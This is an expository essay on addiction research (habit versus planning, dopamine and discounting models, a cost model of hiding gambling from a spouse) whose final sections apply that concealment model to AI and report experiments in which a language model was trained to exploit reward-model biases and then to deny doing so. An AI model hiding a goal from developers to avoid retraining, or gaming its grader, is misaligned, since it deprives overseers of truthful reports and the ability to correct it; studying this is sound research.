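For now, the Bern cases offer a hint. The first patient was taking 16 mg of ropinirole a day when he told the clinic about his giving, apparently without prompting, and also described his eating and his sex life. His wife had already left him by then. The third patient, who had taken half that dose, hid his payments from his wife for years.

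## Laboratory experiments on habit and planning in drug seeking

A solicitor who moves clients' money to his own account month after month may be carrying out a plan or repeating a routine that has worked so far. An observer can't tell which until circumstances change. In the laboratory, researchers have changed circumstances one at a time, first with rats and later with people, to find out whether drug seeking is goal-directed action, chosen for its expected result, or a habit that a cue sets off.

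### The outcome-devaluation test

The standard way to tell the two apart is to make the reward worthless and see whether the behaviour stops. With rats, it works like this:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. In a different cage, the experimenter lets it eat pellets until it wants no more, or makes it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts its presses.
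4. The experimenter compares that count with the count for rats that still want pellets.

Suppose the rats that still want pellets press the lever 20 times a minute. If the full rats press only five times a minute, they had been pressing to get pellets, so their behaviour is goal-directed. If they also press about 20 times, the lever itself is triggering the presses, so their behaviour is a habit. The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because even a habit weakens once a rat receives a few pellets it doesn't want. Without pellets, a rat will slow down only if it combines what it already knows about the lever, that pressing brings pellets, with the fact that it doesn't want any.

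Versions of the test for people usually offer two responses that earn different rewards, such as crisps and water. The participants then have their fill of one reward, or the experimenter tells them it is no longer available. As an informal version, suppose Daniel opens his betting app every evening after dinner, and one day the company announces that it will cancel all of that night's bets. He has no reason to open the app if he bets for the money or the excitement, but he will probably open it anyway if finishing dinner is what prompts him.

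### The habit account

In 2005 the neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed that addiction develops in stages. At first, people take a drug because they expect to enjoy it or feel better. With repetition, cues such as a place or a time of day begin to trigger drug seeking directly. This habit can still weaken if the drug disappoints, but in the final stage, which they call compulsion, it persists even then. They link these changes to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions, and think control passes from its lower (ventral) part to its upper (dorsal) part.

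*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) disputes the habit account and identifies four rat studies as the core evidence for it. The rats learned one response for a drug and another for food. Devaluing the food made the rats seek it less, but devaluing the drug did not reduce their drug seeking.

Experiments with electric shocks support the idea of a compulsive stage. *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* describes one in which 20% of rats that had taken cocaine for 100 days kept responding for it despite mild foot shocks, while rats with only 40 days' experience did not. In another experiment, seeking cocaine led unpredictably to a shock half the time and to a chance to take the drug the other half. All the rats with little cocaine experience stopped seeking it, but some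 with long experience continued. More recently, *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* connected the two kinds of evidence, using a devaluation test in which the experimenters sated rats with cocaine itself.

In the best-known human study, from 2016, the psychologist Karen Ersche and colleagues tested 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 healthy volunteers. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* explains that participants learned which response to each animal picture earned points towards a cash reward. The researchers then told them that some pictures no longer earned points and asked them to respond only to the others. The cocaine users responded to the worthless pictures more often than the volunteers did, although both groups responded about equally to the pictures that still earned points.

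In a second task, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the left or right wrist. After the researchers disconnected one wrist in full view, the cocaine users made no more unnecessary presses than the volunteers, even after long training. But they were worse at avoiding shocks to the wrist that was still connected. Ersche and colleagues concluded that punishment is a poor way to treat cocaine addiction.

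The first task used points for animal pictures, which have nothing to do with cocaine, so at most it shows that cocaine users form habits easily in general. Even that is uncertain, because the cocaine users had learned the task less well. Someone who never learned which picture earns which reward can't adjust when one of the rewards disappears, and will seem to be acting out of habit. Cocaine addiction explained about 13% of the variation in habitual responding. A model that also included accuracy in training, stressful life events and some personality traits explained 31%, and accuracy was the strongest predictor.

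### Rats that solved puzzles for cocaine

In most drug experiments, a rat presses a single lever over and over, which is a good way to produce a habit. People who buy illegal drugs have to find money and a seller and agree a price, often in a different way each day. Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017), in *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, tried to reproduce this variation by giving 34 rats a new puzzle on each of 20 days.

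On day 15, for example, a rat had to press a lever exactly four times and then turn a wheel twice. If it pressed a fifth time, or poked its nose into a hole in the wall instead of turning the wheel, it had to start again. Solving the puzzle gave it five minutes with a second lever that delivered cocaine, followed by a 25-minute wait. The rats improved during each day but never got much above 45% correct, and they started each new puzzle no better than they had started the last.

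The rats still developed behaviour that resembled addiction. They took more cocaine as the weeks passed and worked harder for it when it required more lever presses. Of the 15 rats that completed all the tests, five met at least two of three criteria for addiction-like behaviour. Those five also accepted stronger shocks for cocaine than they had at the start. Blocking dopamine in the lower striatum reduced the rats' puzzle-solving, but blocking it in the upper part, which is associated with habits in the habit account, did not.

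However, Singer and colleagues never devalued the cocaine. They ran the devaluation test on 12 other rats that had never taken a drug and were solving puzzles for sweet pellets. Those rats tried less hard once they were full, and from this the researchers inferred that solving puzzles for cocaine was also goal-directed. The rats in the cocaine experiment could also reach the cocaine lever through persistence alone, because after a rat had failed for 10 or 15 minutes, its next response gave it access.

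When Singer and colleagues removed the tones that signalled a rat had completed part of the puzzle, the rats largely gave up. The researchers took this as a sign that the rats were monitoring the consequences of their actions, but a response that depends on a cue would also stop when the cue disappeared. The experiment does show that rats can develop addiction-like behaviour without repeating one fixed routine to get the drug. It doesn't show how much habit contributes when a fixed routine is available, as it is for someone who buys cigarettes at the same shop every morning.

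### The argument that drug seeking is goal-directed

Hogarth goes further and argues that habit plays only a small part in human addiction. He found 11 devaluation tests in people who used drugs. In eight, drug users adjusted to the loss of a reward as well as other people did, or heavily dependent users adjusted as well as lightly dependent ones. In the other three, including Ersche's picture task, the people who seemed to act out of habit had also learned less about how the task worked. Hogarth thinks they were not very engaged.

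He also reviewed nine tests that used the "two-step task". A participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a yellow screen 70% of the time and a green one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers a further choice that may pay money. Suppose the participant chooses A, happens to land on green, and wins. Someone who repeats what worked will choose A again, while someone who plans will switch to B, because B leads to green more often. Only four of the nine tests found less planning or more repetition among people who used drugs or were more dependent on them.

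Hogarth suggests that some rats in the shock experiments tolerate shocks because they want the drug more. In 11 of 15 animal studies, the animals that persisted under punishment also valued the drug more by a separate measure, such as how hard they would work for it. He adds that rats generally show habits only when they have a single lever. If they can choose between two levers for different rewards, they usually keep adjusting to changes in the rewards' value. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports this even for rats that had received repeated doses of cocaine.

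Hogarth's own explanation is that people with addictions value the drug very highly, especially when they feel bad. In one experiment, smokers chose between points for tobacco and points for food, and then smoked until they wanted no more. Smokers whom the researchers then put in a good mood chose tobacco less often afterwards, which is the result expected in a devaluation test if the choice is goal-directed. Those who reported feeling worse after a procedure to lower their mood chose tobacco more often, although they had just smoked. Daniel's betting could likewise be both carefully planned and a search for relief.

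The human tests do not settle the matter, because only three of the 11 devaluation tests offered a drug. In those three, the drug was tobacco and the participants were young adult smokers. None of the tests devalued cocaine or heroin for people addicted to it.

### Whether these tests can detect human habits

A more basic problem is that researchers in recent experiments have had trouble producing habits in people at all. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that three days of training made people's key presses for snacks habitual, while one day did not. Three later attempts to repeat this failed. Some of the researchers who made these attempts argued that the task was so effective that many people formed a habit on the first day.

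Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, tested that idea on 107 Spanish students. They used money instead of snacks, and devalued one reward by turning it into a loss. Three days of training produced no more habitual responding than one day. Of the students, 71 clearly adjusted their responses and 36 adjusted less, and those 36 tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed two of the earlier studies. Some people who had seemed habitual probably still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later.

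This result supports Hogarth, since it shows how easily an experimenter can mistake goal-directed behavior for a habit. But it also weakens his case, because if healthy people don't form measurable habits on these tasks, the failure to find extra habits in drug users may reflect the tasks more than addiction. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that habits do show up when people have to respond too quickly to think. A man who reaches for a cigarette during an argument may also be acting without time to think.

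Reviews still disagree. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (November 2025) lists reports of weaker goal-directed control in alcohol and gambling disorders, often in proportion to the disorder's severity. *Beyond the brain circuit* (September 2026) calls the shift from goal-directed to habitual behavior a defining feature of addiction.

The evidence is thinner for gambling. In *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, van Timmeren and Clark (2026) found no devaluation studies of people with gambling disorder and six studies that used the two-step task. In three of the six, people with gambling problems planned less than other people. But one of the six tested 30 regular slot-machine players, who planned more in a casino than in a café, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This result is worrying because someone who is deceiving their family about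 gambling may need to plan most when gambling is nearby, although the task only measured choices between symbols.

### When something else is on offer

People with addictions often turn down a drug if they can have something else. Around 2000, the psychologist Carl Hart and colleagues at Columbia University let regular crack cocaine users choose between another dose and five dollars in cash or vouchers. The users often took the five dollars, especially when the dose was small. Hogarth cites several similar experiments in which people chose a drug less often when the alternative was bigger, or when the drug took more effort to get or came later.

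Rats also choose other rewards over drugs. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment in which 94% of rats preferred sweetened water to an injection of cocaine. Marco Venniro and colleagues, at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), offered rats a choice between a drug and time with another rat. The rats chose company over heroin and methamphetamine, according to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019). *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that they preferred company whatever the dose, even if they scored high on measures of addiction, although making them wait for it weakened the effect.

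Alcohol seems to be an exception. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol over a companion, whether a cagemate or a stranger. A second laboratory independently found the same. The researchers don't know why, but one difference is that the rats received alcohol in a different way from the other drugs.

Turning down a drug can also be a habit rather than the result of weighing the options. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats that preferred sweet water to cocaine kept choosing the sweet water even after the researchers had made it unappealing.

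Contingency management applies the same principle to treatment by paying patients for negative drug tests. The psychologist Stephen Higgins and colleagues tried it with cocaine users in 1991. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* reports that their patients stayed off drugs significantly longer than patients in a 12-step programme. The two groups also received different counselling, so the payments may not fully explain the difference. In 1994 Higgins's group gave 40 patients the same counselling and offered vouchers to only half of them. Those offered vouchers averaged 11.7 consecutive weeks off cocaine, compared with 6.0 for the rest.

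The first negative test earned a $2.50 voucher. Each consecutive negative test after that earned $1.25 more than the last, and every three in a row earned a $10 bonus. A patient with 20 negative tests in a row would get $27.50 if the next was also negative. If it was positive, they would get nothing, and the next negative test would earn $2.50 again. With three tests a week for 12 weeks, a perfect record was worth $997.50.

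Patients gain nothing by lying under this scheme, because the clinic pays according to test results, whatever patients say. But they have a reason to cheat on the test, since someone who handed in a friend's drug-free urine would also be paid. This is the human equivalent of reward hacking, and clinics often guard against it by watching patients provide the sample.

### What this does to the word "compulsion"

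If someone will turn down cocaine for five dollars, their desire for it is not irresistible, at least at that moment. The same is true of the American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam, only 5% of whom were still addicted in the year after they came home, according to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* also doubts that anyone experiences drug seeking as an involuntary tic, a comparison Robbins has suggested.

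However, a desire can be very hard to resist without being irresistible. Hart's participants turned down single doses in a laboratory, and they were not trying to quit. Some of Higgins's patients used cocaine despite the vouchers. Many people with addictions keep using even when they lose far more than $27.50 by it, perhaps because a voucher is certain and immediate, while a divorce may be years away. The choice experiments rule out compulsion only in the strictest sense, and philosophers disagree about how hard resistance has to be before an act counts as compelled.

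Addiction researchers still disagree about the word "compulsion". In 2024 *Does compulsion explain addiction?* argued that a shift towards habit does not necessarily produce compulsion. It also criticised Hogarth for attributing goals and habits to entirely separate brain systems, when the areas involved overlap. Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replied that the first paper emphasised the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder and ignored what they have in common. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) then defended their original argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. The disagreement arises partly because many experimenters define compulsion as continued use despite harm. *Are we compulsively chasing rainbows?* objects that people with no disorder who have rarely taken a drug may also continue despite harm.

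It may matter more to a family that someone with an addiction responds to incentives at all. A person who can weigh five dollars against a dose can probably also weigh an awkward confession against a lie. Hiding drug use well takes this kind of flexibility, so someone who sought drugs purely automatically would be easy to catch.

### How cues and plans could work together

Habit and planning could both contribute to drug seeking at different points in the same evening. A cue might start the search for a drug, planning might carry it out, and taking the drug might again be routine. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* describes two ways a cue might start the search. The cue might trigger the response directly, or it might make the person expect the drug and so give them a reason to seek it.

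Habit may explain part of slot machine gambling. In an experiment that van Timmeren and Clark describe, 60 students who had never used a slot machine played 200 spins on each of three visits. They pressed the button faster with practice and varied their bets less, as they would if a habit were forming. But van Timmeren and Clark also note that getting to a casino and finding new money to gamble with take planning, and they count these as problems for the habit account. Scott Stevens, who stole from his employer to play slot machines, may well have pressed the button automatically, but explaining his winnings to his wife probably took deliberate thought.

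This combination would help explain why the experiments disagree. Researchers will tend to find habit when they measure a single lever press, and planning when they measure a choice or a puzzle. They could test this explanation by removing the cue, which should make seeking start less often. If they instead left the cue and blocked the usual route to the drug, a person or rat that was planning should soon find another route, while one relying on habit should keep trying the old one.

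### No experiment on lying

None of these experiments tested lying. Rats cannot make false statements, and Singer's rats had nobody to hide their cocaine from. In the human choice experiments, the researchers usually knew what each person had chosen, so the participants had nothing to conceal. Few studies, if any, have measured both planning and concealment in people with addictions.

A devaluation experiment could test whether people lie out of habit by making the lie useless. Suppose smokers agree to stop for two weeks and report to a researcher every day, losing £5 each time they admit to a cigarette. Halfway through, the researcher announces that admissions will no longer cost anything. Smokers who had been lying to save money should start telling the truth at once, while those who had been lying out of habit should continue for a while. Shame could also keep people from admitting that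 they smoked, so a second group should report anonymously to a computer.

The same study could test planning. A breath test for carbon monoxide mainly detects smoking within the past day, and becomes less reliable as the hours pass. If the researchers moved the test from morning to evening, smokers who were planning their concealment would switch to smoking just after the evening test, while those following a routine would keep smoking at their old times and get caught.

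## Formal models of how one motive gains control

Experiments on habit and planning do not explain how a drug or a bet comes to matter more to someone than their job, marriage and savings. Several researchers have tried to explain this with equations. Three especially influential models differ in whether they attribute the main fault to learning, to the pull of cues or to how people weigh the future.

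### A drug that always beats expectations

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, adapted a method that computer scientists use to train programs by reward. In this method, the value of a situation is the total reward a learner expects to follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction error is the gap between what the learner gets and what it expected. The learning rate is the fraction of that error by which the learner corrects the value each time. Leaving out delays, the rule is:

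error = reward − value

new value = old value + learning rate × error

Suppose an ordinary reward is worth 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. The learned value starts at 0, so the first error is 10 and the value rises to 1. The second error is 9, and the value rises to 1.9. After 44 rewards the value is 9.9. It settles at 10 because the error shrinks towards zero as the value approaches the reward.

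Dopamine neurons seem to signal this error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes recordings from monkeys in which 55% to 80% of these neurons fired faster after an unexpected reward. They did not react to a reward the monkey fully expected, and they slowed down if that reward failed to arrive. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the user expected. Redish represented this as a surge, D, that learning cannot cancel:

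error = the larger of (reward − value + D) and D

If a drug has a reward of 10 and a D of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the drug's value passes 10 on the 23rd use. After that the drug is less rewarding than the user expects, but the error cannot fall below 1, so each use adds 0.1 to the value. The value is about 20 by the 123rd use and about 110 by the 1,023rd. *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction* (Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues, 2009) gives the general result that every use adds at least the learning rate times D.

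The learner in this model chooses each option with a probability proportional to its value. Offered the drug or an ordinary reward worth 10, it picks the drug half the time when the drug's value is 10, two-thirds of the time at 20, and 92% of the time at 110. A larger alternative reward still reduces drug use, as vouchers do in treatment, but a reward of any given size has less effect as use continues. Redish therefore expected vouchers to work best early in an addiction.

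Value also spreads backwards to whatever leads to the drug, such as having cash or knocking on a dealer's door. Redish notes that people with addictions find drugs in very flexible ways, and an "action" in his model can be as complicated as getting money. A lie that regularly comes before a drug should also keep gaining value. This kind of learner finds out what an action is worth by trying it, so the model can explain why Daniel repeats an excuse that has worked, but not how he thinks of a new one.

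Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, accepts that habit learning does not fully explain addiction, since someone who robs a shop to buy drugs is not following a well-practised routine. He now thinks that separate systems for planning and for habit can value the same drug differently. Rats chose sweetened water over cocaine when they could have only one, but they worked harder for cocaine than for the water when each dose required twice as many lever presses as the last. A model in which the drug has a single, ever-growing value cannot explain both results.

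### Tests of the model

Several tests of the model have used an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and there is no error to learn from. When the reward is a drug instead of food, Redish's rule always leaves an error of at least D, so the rat should learn about the light too. Drug users would then keep acquiring new cues that tempt them.

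In 2007 Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran this test with cocaine and found ordinary blocking, contrary to the model. In 2010 Marks and colleagues tested a second prediction. They trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever should become more attractive, because even a small dose adds value. The results did not fit the model, as Redish acknowledges.

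Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, tested nicotine instead. They gave 134 rats either food or infusions of nicotine. For ten days, a light or tone predicted the reward for half the groups and came at unrelated times for the other half. Over the next four days, a second cue predicted the reward for every rat. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced only the second cue, or another that did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue would press both levers about equally.

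Rats that had received food made 69% of their presses on the cue lever if the second cue had been the only useful one, but 59% if the first cue had already predicted the food, which is blocking. The figures for nicotine were 55% and 57%, so blocking did not appear. However, neither nicotine group had clearly learned anything about the second cue, so there may have been too little learning to block for the result to show much.

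The researchers then selected the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. Redish treats this result as confirming his model for the minority of animals that come to overvalue a drug. Seven rats are too few to support that conclusion, because an experiment that small could easily miss a real drop.

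Jaffe and colleagues suggest that nicotine strengthens the bursts of firing that signal an error, while cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and tends to reduce firing. If they are right, the model fits nicotine better than cocaine, the drug Redish built it around.

The idea behind the model has better support. When Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons as an expected reward arrived, the rats learned about an added cue they would normally have ignored. Redish also predicted that experienced users would show two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Later studies found both, though in different parts of the same brain region. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* still describes a persistent error as a leading explanation of why drug cues trigger craving.

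### Whether the rest of the person stays the same

Redish thought it highly unlikely that a value could grow forever. In one variant of his model, each dose reduces the effect of later rewards by 1%, which leaves 37% of the original effect after 100 doses and keeps all values finite.

Dezfouli and colleagues raise a more serious objection to the original model's almost perfectly narrow drive, which leaves choices between other rewards as sensible as ever. They point to evidence that long-term cocaine use dulls people's response to other rewards, including money. In their version, the brain measures every reward against a baseline that rises slowly with drug use. If the surge D is 1 and the baseline has risen by 0.6, the surge has the effect of only 0.4. The drug's value eventually stops growing, and the model reproduces the blocking seen with cocaine in the 2007 experiment. But everything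 else becomes less rewarding too, and the simulated user becomes more impulsive about ordinary rewards.

Drugs may also affect planning. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* reports that dopamine also signals prediction errors about events that involve no reward. A drug could therefore distort what people learn about how one event leads to another, and they need that knowledge to plan.

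Gambling is harder for the 2004 model to explain, because no drug supplies the surge. *Disordered gambling*, a review, points out that the model implies that drugs have a unique power to cause addiction. In 2007 Redish and colleagues built a different model for gambling, in which wins raise the value of betting while losses make the learner decide that it was in a different kind of situation. Daniel might win on a home match and conclude that home matches pay, then lose on the next and decide that matches in the rain are a different kind of bet. The loss would not lower his estimate of home matches. This comes close to a formal account of self-deception, and it would also let him sincerely tell Ruth that he usually wins.

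### Wanting without liking

In all these models, craving builds up from past rewards. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argue that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", a pull that makes them attractive and hard to ignore. They call this pull "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure itself. They argue that dopamine is responsible for neither the pleasure nor learning about it.

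Some of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their paws and stick out their tongues at pleasant tastes and gape at unpleasant ones. Changing dopamine signals altered how strongly rats pursued a reward but not these reactions. Changing the brain's opioid signals did alter the reactions. A person could therefore want a drug more each year without enjoying it more.

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013; a different Robinson) tested whether a cue could become attractive without any new learning. Twelve rats learned that when one lever appeared with a particular sound, they would get a squirt of water in the mouth about three times as salty as the sea. They soon turned away whenever that lever appeared. A second lever signalled sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing.

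After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any salt water. The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they still ignored the third. Several days later, after their salt levels had returned to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

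A learner that relies only on past rewards should have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues had proposed a formula for this kind of change in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). In a simplified form:

wanting = learned value + log κ

Here κ (kappa) stands for the current state of the brain and body, and equals 1 in the state in which the learning took place. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so in that state wanting equals the learned value. If the lever's learned value is −2 and a lack of salt raises κ to 50, the natural logarithm of κ adds 3.9 and wanting rises to 1.9.

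Liking changed along with wanting, so the experiment does not show wanting without liking. Most of the rats made pleased faces at the lever. When they later tasted the salt water again, their reactions were mostly pleased, and signs of disgust fell to less than half their earlier level. The experiment does show that wanting can change at once with internal state. Robinson and Berridge infer that drugs could amplify wanting in the same way, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

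If wanting depends on state and on cues, some broken promises are not lies. Daniel might tell Ruth at breakfast that he will never bet again, and believe it, because nothing at breakfast makes him want to. A bad afternoon and a televised match could change that by eight o'clock. The theory explains this promise much better than the secret email address, which he set up in advance and kept using on days when he felt no urge. In earlier studies, rats short of salt often failed to choose actions that would earn it until they had tasted it again, so a sudden pull towards a cue does not automatically affect an animal's plans.

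Strong wanting does not remove choice altogether. Holton and Berridge (2014) argue for a position between compulsion and choice. To illustrate the view that addiction is pure compulsion, they cite an alcoholic, quoted or possibly invented by the psychologist William James, who said he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. A man who really would do that has stopped weighing risks, so he would probably be bad at keeping secrets.

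### Preferences that reverse as the moment approaches

The psychiatrist George Ainslie proposed an explanation that does not depend on what drugs do to dopamine. People value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Ainslie argued that this value falls steeply over the first part of a delay and more gently after that, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the size of the reward, k measures how impatient the person is, and D is now the delay rather than the dopamine surge.

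Suppose Daniel can get 50 units of enjoyment from a bet on Saturday, or 100 from using the money for something else on Tuesday, three days later. His discount rate, k, is 1 per day.

| When Daniel considers it | Value of the bet | Value of waiting | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, five days ahead | 50 / (1 + 5) = 8.3 | 100 / (1 + 8) = 11.1 | Waiting |
| Thursday, two days ahead | 50 / (1 + 2) = 16.7 | 100 / (1 + 5) = 16.7 | Neither |
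| Saturday | 50 / (1 + 0) = 50 | 100 / (1 + 3) = 25 | The bet |

The only thing that changes between Monday and Saturday is how close the bet is. If value instead fell by the same percentage with each day of delay, his preference would never reverse. If it halved daily, for example, he would prefer the bet both on Monday, by 1.6 to 0.4, and on Saturday, by 50 to 12.5.

People with addictions discount the future faster than others on average, and Redish cites evidence that the rate helps to predict relapse. Treatments in which people vividly imagine their own future have reduced both discounting and drug use, although the change in discounting may not be what reduced the drug use. Many individuals' choices do not fit the hyperbolic formula well. Redish included hyperbolic discounting in his 2004 model but thought that the dopamine surge, rather than discounting, traps people in addiction.

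### Planning against the habit

On Monday, Daniel has a reason to stop himself from betting on Saturday, and he can do so with the same skills he uses to hide his betting. He can predict when he will be tempted and how he would give in, then block that route in advance. This is called self-binding, or precommitment. For example, gamblers can ask casinos to ban them, and in Britain a free scheme called GAMSTOP lets people block themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months.

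On Monday, waiting is worth 2.8 more than the bet, so Daniel should accept any ban if the effort and embarrassment it involves amount to less than 2.8. By Friday he prefers the bet and would not sign, and a ban that he could cancel on Saturday would be no use to him.

Ainslie also described a way to resist without outside help, which is to treat a single choice as a decision about a whole series. Redish gives the example of a drinker who wants one beer but recognises that going to the bar means many. This method is hard for someone as impatient as Daniel. On Saturday, he values betting 25 more than waiting. Viewed from that day, he values waiting only 2.8 more than betting for the next Saturday, and 2.2 more for the one after. Waiting would come out ahead only if he believed that this one choice would settle every Saturday for more than a year.

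Precommitment also counts against the idea that a drive takes over the whole person. In 2010 Kurth-Nelson and Redish proved that it requires a system that can value the same thing in more than one way at once. A learner with a single value for gambling would never pay to keep itself out of a casino.

Telling Ruth and handing over his bank cards would be one of the most useful ways for Daniel to bind himself. The discounting model therefore predicts that people will be readiest to confess when their next chance to gamble or take the drug is some way off, and most secretive just before it. Nobody seems to have tested this. The model also predicts that someone who confesses sincerely may lie again, because on Saturday Daniel will have a reason to tell Ruth he needs a card for petrol.

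### Adding another person

None of the three models includes a person who acts on her beliefs, as Ruth does. In Redish's model, for example, the world changes because the learner acts or because of some outside process, such as a tone followed by food. The model could represent a wife only as another outside process. But Ruth will take over the bank account if she thinks Daniel is betting, whether or not he is. He can avoid that by not betting or by keeping her from finding out, and the second may be easier for him.

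A simple calculation shows when it does. Let a month of betting be worth b to Daniel. If Ruth knows about it, she stops it with probability q, and her anger costs him a. Hiding takes effort c and fails with probability p. If it fails, Ruth reacts as she would have done anyway, but the deceit adds x to her anger. If stopping is worth 0, his other options are worth:

betting openly = (1 − q)b − a

betting and hiding it = (1 − pq)b − p(a + x) − c

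Hiding is better than betting openly whenever (1 − p)(qb + a) > c + px. The term qb measures their conflict of interest, which is how much of what he wants she would take away, and a covers anger and shame. The first row below uses b = 10, q = 0.8, a = 5, p = 0.1, x = 5 and c = 2, and each later row changes only what it describes.

| Situation | Stop | Bet openly | Bet and hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
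| Starting point | 0 | −3 | **6.2** |
| Ruth would not be angry about the betting (a = 0) | 0 | 2 | **6.7** |
| She would neither be angry about it nor interfere (a = 0, q = 0) | 0 | **10** | 7.5 |
| Hiding fails 80% of the time | **0** | −3 | −6.4 |
| Hiding fails 80% of the time and betting is worth 110 | 0 | 17 | **29.6** |
| Hiding fails 95% of the time and betting is worth 110 | 0 | **17** | 14.9 |

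Even if the betting causes no anger or shame, Daniel does best by hiding it as long as Ruth would try to stop him. If she wouldn't interfere either, hiding it is wasted effort. When discovery is likely, he stops, as most doctors under random drug testing apparently did, but only while the drive is moderate. If the value of betting has grown to 110, as a drug's value did in the earlier example, he keeps hiding it at a risk of discovery that would have made him stop before. When discovery is almost certain, he bets in front of her. Concealment should therefore be rarer among people whose use is both intense and obvious.

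We can use the same reasoning to see when concealment turns into lying. If Ruth never asks where the money went, silence is enough, and she can't catch him in a false statement. If she asks, silence would make her suspicious, because a man with nothing to hide would answer. He then has to choose between telling the truth and lying, and to lie successfully he has to judge what she will believe.

Daniel's lies will not all be about gambling. He lied about his bonus because the true figure would have led Ruth to the missing savings. A planner of this kind has a reason to lie about anything that would let her work out the truth, which could include his salary, his working hours and whom he met for lunch. These lies could look as if dishonesty had spread beyond gambling, so researchers would need to check whether each lie helps hide the gambling before concluding that it had.

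The calculation assumes Daniel is more rational than most people, and each of the three models suggests how he might fall short. His estimate of b may be far higher than any pleasure he gets, and it may jump when a match comes on. He may also give too little weight to being caught. With a k of 1 per day, an argument that would cost him 10 today counts for 0.3 if it is 30 days away. A very impatient person is therefore likely to hide things more readily but do it badly, choosing stories that get him through tonight but are exposed within the month.

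Hiding can be the best plan for anyone who wants something, expects someone else to prevent it and can influence what that person believes. The calculation doesn't depend on dopamine, craving or shame, so it would also apply to an AI model with a reinforced goal, if the model could predict that its developers would retrain it after finding out about the goal.

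## Experiments on AI models trained towards a narrow goal

Researchers can test the claims about motive, skill and character more directly in AI models than in people, because they can compare a trained language model with an untrained copy. The main weakness is that researchers often train the behaviour into the model on purpose, so their experiments show what training can produce, which may differ from what ordinary training produces.

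### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second program that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can raise its score by exploiting them, which is a form of reward hacking. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which described a model whose hidden objective was to exploit these biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later built a public version from Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, and described it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

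Both versions went through three stages of training:

1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for numbers with unnecessary decimal places.
2. They rewarded answers that exploited most of these biases, and held a few biases back.
3. They had another program try to extract the objective, and trained the model towards answers that kept it secret.

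After the second stage, the models also exploited the biases that the researchers had held back, which they could have learned about only from the documents. This looks more like a reinforced goal than a habit, which would have covered only the biases they had practised. In the public version, however, the behaviour carried over to the held-back biases when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, but not when it was trained to imitate high-scoring answers.

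The third stage taught the model to deny what it was doing. One user asked why the public version had given a figure both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28. Before the third stage, the model blamed a bias in the reward models used in its training. Afterwards, it replied that it found odds helpful. Its confession rate fell to nearly zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret.

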